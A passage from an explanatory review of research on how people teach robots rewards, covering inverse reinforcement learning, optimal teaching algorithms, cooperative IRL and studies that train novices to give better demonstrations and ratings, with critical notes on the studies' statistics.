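A teacher can correct such errors by watching the learner. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) describes a teacher that doesn't know how the learner updates its reward. In each round, the teacher picks a starting state, watches the learner do one run from there, and uses IRL to infer the learner's current policy. It then gives a demonstration that is likely under the best policy but unlikely under the learner's. If the robot already avoids the laptop but still tilts the cup, the next demonstration would show it keeping the cup upright. The method worked in a simulated driving task, though the teacher was again an algorithm that knew the true reward.

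### Showing a task and doing it

People don't calculate constraints, but they do change their behaviour when they teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this by assuming that a teacher favours demonstrations from which a learner would infer the right reward:

P(demonstration | reward) ∝ P(learner infers reward | demonstration)^α

A larger α means the teacher concentrates more on the clearest demonstrations. Suppose the arm can take either of two equally short routes, one over a paper notebook on the table and one over bare table. A user who minds the arm passing over the notebook always takes the bare route, while a user who doesn't mind and is just doing the task takes each route half the time.

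If a robot starts out considering both kinds of user equally likely, seeing the bare route raises the probability that the user minds to 67%, while seeing the notebook route lowers it to zero. A user who doesn't mind can therefore best show this by going over the notebook. The formula gives that choice a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.33) = 75% when α is 1, and 96% when α is 3.

Ho and colleagues tested the idea with online workers. In one experiment, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals on a grid. Some just did the task, and others showed a partner where the goal was. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people showing a partner took the more revealing path in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task.

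In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid where some tile colours were safe and others lost them points. Those who were teaching visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over them, which would not help someone just trying to reach the goal. An ordinary IRL algorithm learned the rewards more accurately from these demonstrations than from those of people who weren't teaching, even though it assumed that everyone was simply doing the task.

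### Teaching as a cooperative game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why a good demonstration can differ from a good performance. It models teaching as a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore benefits from giving up a little reward now if doing so helps the robot earn more later.

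In their example, the person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51:

| The person makes | Value to the person | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

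An expert working alone would make two staples, but the robot would then infer that staples are much more valuable and make only those. By making one staple and one paperclip instead, the person loses 0.02 in reward from the demonstration but gains 4.1 from what the robot produces afterward. For the same reason, a user might guide the cup past two objects to show that both are safe, even though the shortest route passes neither.

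For larger tasks with a linear reward, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues choose the path that maximizes

w · f(path) − η × |f(w) − f(path)|²

Here f(path) lists the path's feature totals, f(w) lists the totals the robot would expect from someone with weights w, and η sets how much the person cares about teaching. The experiment used a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of weights and maximum entropy IRL as the learner. The teaching paths led to significantly lower regret than expert paths. In one case, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching path visited both good areas.

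Regret was lowest when the robot assumed a moderate β. At a very low β, the robot learns nothing from the path. At a very high β, it expects the same path under many different rewards, so the teacher can't use the path to show which reward is right.

Computing the best strategies for the person and the robot is hard because the number of possibilities grows quickly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor. In the resulting solutions, the person teaches and the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching, which earns the person more reward.

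### A robot that expects good examples

If the robot knows that a teacher picked the examples, it can also learn from what the teacher didn't show. Brown and Niekum's Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL) looks for rewards that make the demonstrations look both optimal and informative:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ × gap) × P(actions in D | R)

The second factor comes from ordinary Bayesian IRL. To calculate the gap, the algorithm runs SCOT for the candidate reward R and compares how informative the actual demonstrations are with how informative the same number of SCOT's demonstrations would be. A larger λ represents a stronger assumption that the teacher chose informative demonstrations. If two rewards explain the actions equally well but have gaps of 0.1 and 0.4, the first is about 20 times as probable as the second when λ is 10.

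In one example, a teacher gives a single demonstration in a row of orange, white and black cells. Many preferences would explain it equally well. BIO-IRL infers that the teacher likes orange and black equally and prefers both to white, because a teacher who liked black best would have started at the left end and gone all the way to the right.

In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. But SCOT had chosen the demonstrations, so the teacher behaved exactly as the robot assumed.

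### When the user isn't teaching

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. The paper calls people "literal" if they just do the task and "pedagogic" if they choose actions to teach the robot. A literal robot assumes a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic one.

In the notebook example, suppose the robot assumes that anyone who didn't mind would always go over the notebook to show it. If it sees the bare route, it becomes certain that the user minds, and no later demonstration could change its conclusion. But a literal user who doesn't mind takes that route half the time. A literal robot would put the probability that the user minds at only 67% and could still correct itself.

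Milli and Dragan proved that the four combinations always rank in this order, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. Pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. Literal robot, pedagogic person
3. Literal robot, literal person
4. Pedagogic robot, literal person

Each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes, so the first combination is at least as good as the second, and the third is at least as good as the fourth. The second is at least as good as the third because the pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot and does no worse with it than a literal person would. A robot that wrongly assumes a literal person therefore never does worse than one that wrongly assumes a pedagogic person.

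They then ran both robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations from Ho and colleagues. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people told to teach, though this difference could be due to chance. One reason is that not everyone told to teach does so. The pedagogic model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop alone wouldn't have made the pedagogic robot less accurate than the literal one, so people must also differ from the model in other ways.

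Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people better didn't help. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example, which we can adapt to the coffee task. Three users don't care about the laptop, and two of them go over it and one goes close beside it. Six users do care, and two go close beside it and four go around.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who mind go close beside the laptop | 33% of the time | 67% of the time |
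| Probability that a user who goes close beside it minds | 50% | 67% |

Both models correctly describe the users who don't mind. Model 1 also matches those who do, so it predicts the routes better. But two of the three users who went close beside the laptop did mind, so Model 2 gives the better inference. Its error happens to cancel the robot's mistaken starting assumption that both kinds of user are equally common. This doesn't contradict the result by Hong and colleagues that a more accurate model of people limits the error in the reward, because an improvement to the model can lower the maximum error without reducing the actual error.

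Milli and Dragan suggest having the robot treat demonstrations as ordinary attempts at the task, not as lessons, and helping people to teach it. The evidence comes from one small grid task, and a robot that could recognize when someone was teaching might do better than one that always or never assumes this.

### Which feedback constrains the reward most

SCOT chooses only demonstrations. Larian and colleagues extended the approach to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, again assuming a teacher who never makes mistakes. With only five queries, demonstrations do best because each one compares the chosen action with every alternative at each step, while a comparison adds only one constraint. In another test on one small grid, demonstrations stayed ahead at every number of queries up to 20, although comparisons had nearly caught up by 15.

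With unlimited feedback, comparisons do best because they can rank any two routes, including routes from different starting points. Demonstrations show that the best route from a given start beats the alternatives, but never which of two bad routes is worse. Every constraint from a demonstration, correction or stop could also come from a comparison, so unlimited comparisons can't do worse than the other types. Stops are the most limited, since each concerns only features that appear in the interrupted run. If the cup stays level throughout, pressing stop reveals nothing about tilt.

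These results count each piece of feedback as one query, although a demonstration takes a person more physical effort than a comparison.

### Why one room may not be enough

Some ambiguity remains however much feedback the teacher gives. Suppose a laptop and a phone always lie together on the table, so that every route passes both or neither. The user wants to protect the laptop and doesn't mind about the phone:

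| | Laptop weight | Phone weight | Penalty for passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Equal weights | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Wrong way round | 0 | −3 | −3 |

All three rewards score every route identically, so no demonstration, comparison, correction or stop at this table can distinguish them. If someone moves the phone away, a robot that has learned the third reward will carry the coffee over the laptop to avoid the phone.

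Larian and colleagues proved a general version of this result: if feature totals can differ in a second environment in a way they can't in the first, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but not all feedback from the second. They also calculated the remaining ambiguity for 200 small grids and found that it varied greatly with the layout. In one pair of grids, teaching in the first produced a reward that worked in both, but teaching only in the second did not. Choosing a good environment can therefore help more than collecting extra feedback in a poor one.

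Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), chooses the environments before the feedback:

1. List every distinct constraint that any available feedback could supply in any of the training environments.
2. Pick the environment that can supply the most uncovered constraints, and repeat until the chosen environments can supply them all.
3. Within those environments, pick the piece of feedback that conveys the most uncovered constraints, and repeat until none are left.

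This order reduces the number of environments first and the amount of feedback second. That makes sense if rearranging a room takes more effort than answering another question, but it can require more feedback than a method that uses more rooms.

The researchers tested HSCOT on two kinds of simulated grid, one with lava. Each test used 50 layouts with the same reward weights and held out ten for evaluation. The comparison method picked the same total amount of feedback at random across the training layouts. HSCOT had zero regret on the unseen ordinary grids with all four types of feedback, and almost none on the unseen lava grids. Random selection left some regret in every case.

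HSCOT also used slightly fewer layouts on average:

| Feedback | Ordinary grids, HSCOT | Ordinary grids, random | Lava grids, HSCOT | Lava grids, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Random selection covered only a small fraction of the constraints even though it used at least as many layouts, so the choice of layouts and feedback mattered more than the number of layouts. When the feedback was random, stops worked better than comparisons on the lava grids because stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava, whereas two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched it.

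Even with HSCOT, stops were sometimes not enough. In one set of 50 lava grids, they left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three types of feedback left none.

No people took part, and HSCOT needs the true weights to decide what to show. It also treats every answer as a hard constraint, so a single mistake by a real teacher could rule out the true reward. A small set of examples increases this risk because fewer other examples could reveal the mistake.

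## Training people to teach robots

The algorithms that choose the best examples need the true reward weights, but a user who could write those down could give them to the robot directly. Researchers at King's College London therefore train novices on practice tasks for which the ideal answers are known. A novice sees how far each of their answers is from the ideal one, then teaches the robot something else without help. The training is useful only if the skill carries over to tasks for which nobody has calculated the ideal answers.

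### Giving rewards with a slider

In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) tested this with people who rewarded the moves of a small robot arm. A screen showed the gripper's position as a dot and a possible move as an arrow, and the participant dragged a slider to reward the move. During training, a second bar showed the ideal reward beside the participant's own.

In the first task, the arm has to reach a target point. With lengths in millimetres, the ideal reward is

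reward = −0.01 × (distance² + move²)

where the distance is from the gripper to the target before the move. From 30 mm away, a move that lands on the target scores −0.01 × (900 + 900) = −18, while a timid move of 10 mm scores −10. A 10 mm move in the wrong direction also scores −10, because the formula ignores direction. A novice would probably expect the move that lands on the target to score highest.

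The formula makes sense because the robot adds up rewards over time. A gripper that stays 30 mm away loses 9 points at every step. With no discounting, reaching the target in one move loses 18 points in total, and three moves of 10 mm lose 10 + 5 + 2 = 17. The best policy covers about 62% of the remaining distance at each step and loses 14.6. A person who gives a move extra credit for getting closer to the target counts a benefit that the algorithm will count again. The experiments on praise suggest that people tend to judge a move by where it leads.

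The robot learns by least-squares policy iteration. It assumes that the value of a move, including everything that follows, is a weighted sum of eight features. These are the squares of the two position coordinates, the squares of the two move coordinates, and the four products of a position coordinate and a move coordinate. It calculates the weights as

ω = (Ψᵀ(Ψ − γΨ′))⁻¹ Ψᵀj

Here j lists the person's rewards, Ψ contains the features of the rated moves, and Ψ′ contains the features of the moves that the current policy would make next. The robot then changes its policy to favour the moves with the highest value, recalculates Ψ′ and ω, and repeats these steps until the weights settle. Eight unknown weights require at least eight rewards (the teaching dimension). Each person gives exactly that many, so there are no extra rewards to average out a mistake.

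Sun and colleagues state that the error in the weights is proportional to the error in the rewards, but the reward error only sets an upper limit on the weight error, and only if Ψ and Ψ′ stay fixed. With one feature and one rated move, the formula becomes ω = j / (ψ − γψ′). If ψ is 4, ψ′ is 3 and γ is 0.9, the denominator is 1.3, so a reward that is wrong by 1 makes the weight wrong by 0.77. With several features, wrong rewards can also change the policy, and therefore ψ′. If ψ′ became 4, the denominator would fall to 0.4, and the same mistake would shift the weight by 2.5. More accurate rewards should usually improve the robot's behaviour, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

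The training has five stages, each of which teaches one aspect of the formula:

1. **Equal cases.** The gripper starts at different points the same distance from the target, and every move has the same length and points at the target. All the rewards should be equal.
2. **Direction.** Only the direction of the move changes, and the rewards should still be equal.
3. **Distance.** The gripper starts farther and farther away, so the reward falls.
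4. **Size of the move.** The gripper starts as far away as possible and the moves get longer. The last one reaches the target and gets the lowest reward, −100.
5. **Mixed practice.** The positions and moves are random.

### What the training changed

Ten people did these exercises with the ideal reward on screen, and ten others did them without it. Before and after, everyone also taught a second task that they never practised, in which the arm had to reach a line, such as a conveyor belt. These are the changes in the guided group:

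| Measure | Trained task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the person's rewards | −83% | −64% |
| Error in the robot's path | −89% (p = 0.013) | −70% (p = 0.27) |
| Total penalty along the path | −98% (p = 0.006) | −91% (p = 0.16) |

The unguided group did not improve significantly on any measure. Guided participants gave much more accurate rewards, even on the new task, but the paper's headline figure of a 70% improvement in the robot's performance on that task could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues suggest that several policies earn the same total reward on the line task, which would make both robot measures less sensitive. That explanation doesn't fit well with the 91% fall in the total penalty, because the policies must have earned very different totals. A few robots that did extremely badly before the training could have made the average changes large but not statistically significant.

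The p-values for the reward errors, 9.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 4.73 × 10⁻⁹, are also too small for this design. With ten people measured before and after, the researchers' test can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002, even if everyone improves. They probably pooled the individual ratings into 80 pairs, treating each person's eight ratings as if they came from eight people. The improvement is large enough that it is probably real, but the p-values overstate how certain it is.

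The new task was also very similar to the old one. Its ideal reward used the same formula, but with distance to a line instead of a point. A user teaching the coffee task would have to weigh tilt against distance to the laptop, and none of the exercises covered that kind of trade-off. Participants were learning to reproduce the researchers' reward, so the study doesn't show whether the training helps people express their own preferences.

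Sun and colleagues trained ten more people to show the arm the right moves instead of rewarding its moves. On the trained task, demonstrations gave more accurate paths for the first 2.8 seconds of a run, and rewards did after that. On the new task, rewards did better after 0.7 seconds. The results in the table come from one-second runs, so demonstrations would have been the better way to teach the trained task at that length.

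### Scores and corrected arrows

The King's College group had tried simpler forms of guidance before. For *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, Aoyama and Howard (2021) had 32 people teach a motorized pendulum by choosing two of its states, each an angle and a speed. The computer supplied the correct motor command for each state, with some noise. In one guided trial, half of the participants saw a score for their choice:

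score = 100 × |det Φ|

Φ contains the features of the two states. If both feature vectors have length 1, the score is 100 times the sine of the angle between them. States whose vectors are at right angles score 100, and states whose vectors are 10 degrees apart score 17. The second score is low because the two states give the robot almost the same information, so a little noise can cause a large error.

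With the score on screen, the guided group's choices improved by an average of 39 points, while the other group's got worse by 4. The robot's error also fell, but not significantly (p = 0.062). When the score was removed, almost all of the improvement on the trained task disappeared. Yet on a second task, the guided group chose states that scored 35 points higher than before (p = 0.029 for the comparison with the other group). It is hard to see why a skill would transfer to a new task without lasting on the old one, so this result needs to be replicated.

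Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, gave more direct help. The researchers chose the arm's positions in advance, and participants drew an arrow to show the right action in each. The guided group then saw the ideal arrow beside their own, and repeated the exercise for eight rounds. Because the positions were fixed and the robot learned by fitting a formula to the arrows, smaller errors in the arrows did guarantee a lower maximum error in what the robot learned.

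Zhu and colleagues ran the experiment with 32 people on a simulated arm and another 32 on a real one. The table shows how much the robot's error fell in the guided groups:

| Test | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Trained task, with guidance | 69% | 88% |
| Trained task, without guidance | 51% | About 76% |
| New task, without guidance | 50% | 77% |

The paper's headline improvement of 78.83% is the average of the first row, so it comes from people who could still see the ideal arrows on screen. The other rows are a better guide to what people had learned, and these rows still show large gains. Eight rounds of seeing the right answer may have worked better than one trial with a score because people can't tell from a score how to improve.

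The unguided participants often made the mistake of drawing long arrows straight at the target. When the robot did badly, most of them changed the arrows' direction but not their length. The later slider exercises have separate stages for direction and size.

### Practice with augmented reality

The strongest evidence that people can learn to teach robots comes from demonstrations. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, first used a simulator to find out which demonstrations a robot learns from best. They gave it sets of 30 demonstrations, all of which completed the task:

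| What varied between demonstrations | Success at grasping | Success at inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, apart from the starting point | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| The path | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| The angle of the gripper | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The timing | 2.5% | 0% |

So a person who completes the task every time can still be a poor teacher. The researchers turned the most successful pattern into cues in an augmented-reality headset. Participants moved real objects by hand while a virtual gripper followed their fingertips. A tube marked the path, colours showed whether the gripper was at a good angle, and a bar showed when they were moving too fast.

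Ten novices practised 90 demonstrations with these cues, and ten others practised without them. Both groups then recorded new demonstrations with no cues, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's data for each task. The success rates of a real Franka arm were:

| Task | Trained with cues | Practised without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the practice block, before training | 14% | 17% |
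| Lifting the practice block, after training | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube | 91% | 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Two months later: grasping past an obstacle | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Two months later: lifting five kinds of fruit | 84.6% | 45.6% |

On the practice block, every person trained with cues improved more than every person who practised without them, so the effect is clear even though the groups were small. Practice alone did not improve performance on that task. The advantage lasted two months without a refresher. In the obstacle task, people demonstrated routes on both sides and their robots used both, which shows that people hadn't just memorized one path.

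Ten more people got live warnings about problems such as collisions, speed and moves the arm couldn't make, both during practice and while recording. Their robots succeeded 20% of the time with the block, 27% with the cube, and never with the two objects. The two kinds of help differed in content as well as timing, so this doesn't prove that training beats live feedback in general. Earlier work by Sakr and colleagues, which the 2025 paper cites, combined augmented reality with a measure of information to reduce the number of demonstrations people needed to give, without making their teaching less effective.

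Experts designed the cues in the 2026 study for one robot and one learning algorithm, which copies actions. A habit of demonstrating everything the same way could mislead a robot that infers a reward. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying assumes that the user was paying attention to any feature that varies little across demonstrations. Someone trained to follow the same path every time would keep a steady distance from the laptop even if they didn't care about it, and the robot would conclude that they did. Demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning should also include close choices between routes, which a single recommended path would leave out.

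### Letting the robot set the lessons

A robot can also train its teacher through the demonstrations it requests. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that asks for easy demonstrations first. After one full demonstration, the robot practises from positions near the end of it. When it succeeds in at least 70% of attempts from one position, it adds an earlier one. Occasionally, it asks the person for a demonstration that starts slightly farther from the goal than the last.

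In a study of 26 people, 18 of whom had some experience of machine learning, participants used a joystick to make a simulated robot arm push a cube past an obstacle. Half of them taught a robot that asked for help with easy cases first and gradually moved to harder ones, and the rest taught one that asked for help wherever it was least certain. People answered the gradual requests in about 60% less time, with a median of 5 failed attempts instead of 11, though the two groups rated the workload about the same. Of the 13 people who received gradual requests, 8 noticed the progression from easy to hard, and 7 said they later chose their own demonstrations that way.

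After the guidance, everyone chose and gave ten demonstrations without help. The median success rate of the resulting policies was 90% in the gradual group and 0% in the other. On a task with a second obstacle, it was 45% and 0%. The researchers trained each group's policies with that group's own algorithm, so these differences don't measure teaching skill alone. When both algorithms learned the first task from the same expert's demonstrations, the gradual one succeeded 100% of the time and the other about 40%.

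The change within each group is more informative. The median improvement from before to after the guidance was 15 percentage points in the gradual group and zero in the other, so the algorithm was probably responsible for much of the 90%. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice, since nobody in the study practised without a robot's requests.

### Training people to fit a preference model

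In all these studies, people learned to supply better data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead trained people to compare clips the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Some participants learned to calculate each clip's summed reward, and others learned to calculate its regret. They practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs of clips. Each condition had ten people.

The researchers tested whether the training carried over by teaching people in a delivery game and then collecting comparisons in a space game with different rewards. People trained to use summed reward still followed that model significantly more closely than untrained people did, but people trained to use regret did not follow the regret model significantly more closely. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and regret is harder to calculate because it requires working out the best possible behaviour.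 Untrained people also already followed the regret model fairly closely, so the training had less room to help.

Answers that fit the model better didn't always produce a better reward. In the original game, training people to use summed reward made their answers match the model, but the rewards learned from those answers performed worse than those learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity that summed reward leaves when clips are equally long. Answers based on regret contain some information about what the robot should do next, which the training may have removed.

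An easier option is to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly towards summed reward, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping they would judge each clip by how its outcome changed their prospects, but this moved them significantly towards regret instead. Designers therefore have to test a question on people before relying on it.

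Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking both kinds of question, because the answers contain different information. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision.

### Should people adapt to the algorithm?

Training people means changing their behaviour to suit the robot. Engineers could instead choose an algorithm that suits people, and one experiment allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Chuang and colleagues asked people to teach a virtual dog to go home from any of four tiles. The dog started beside the door, so the teacher first had to drive it away by punishing the correct move and then teach it to come back.

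When the dog considered only immediate rewards, people succeeded about half of the time. When it had a discount factor of 0.9, they succeeded less than a quarter of the time. Some people could preview how each possible reward would change the dog's plans. This saved them a few steps when they succeeded but did not significantly raise their success rate. Changing the learner therefore helped far more than giving the teacher extra information, although a preview is much less than a course of training.

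The best learner also depends on the task. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, the dogs that were easiest to teach treated feedback as evidence that an action was right. In this task, similar dogs learned only 26% to 33% of the time. These dogs gave old feedback as much weight as new feedback, which probably made it hard to reverse the first lesson. The most successful dogs mostly replaced their old estimate each time they received a new reward.

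Fitting the algorithm to people is harder when they want to do things the interface doesn't allow. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked how they would help. Many of the 204 answers described familiar signals, such as praise, corrections and demonstrations. But people also wanted to give the robot a map, fit it with a better gripper or remove some of the vases from the room. Hilpert and colleagues describe the participants as switching between the roles of coach, engineer and designer, whereas most teaching interfaces accept only a coach's signals.

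Some participants chose to do nothing, either to let the robot explore or because it was already doing well. A robot can't tell from silence alone which reason applies. The participants only described what they would do, so they might behave differently with a robot that responded to them.

People adapt to robots even without training, and sometimes for no benefit. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers and compared when each robot learned with when its teacher would have thought it was learning. In some experiments, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and apparent responsiveness still led people to exaggerate their movements and change their timing. In another, the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations but learned only after the session. People who taught it placed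 more importance on varied examples than those whose robot stayed still.

A robot's visible behaviour can therefore make people better or worse at teaching it. Dallas and colleagues recommend matching these cues to what the robot is learning. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) describes one way to do this. A headset displays the robot's inferred trajectories over the real scene, in colours that change as its estimate changes, and a wristband prompts the person to give more useful input. But seeing more of the learning process can take more effort. In the papers that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, robots that hid part of the process were simpler to teach but left people with less idea of what the robots had learned.

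Training makes most sense for people who will teach the same kind of robot often. An operator who records thousands of demonstrations could easily make up the time spent on 90 practice runs, especially if the skill lasts for months. Someone who only wants to teach a coffee-carrying arm to avoid a laptop would put far more effort into the practice than into the task. An update to the learning algorithm could also make the trained habits less useful, and none of the King's College studies tested whether people's skills carried over to a different algorithm.
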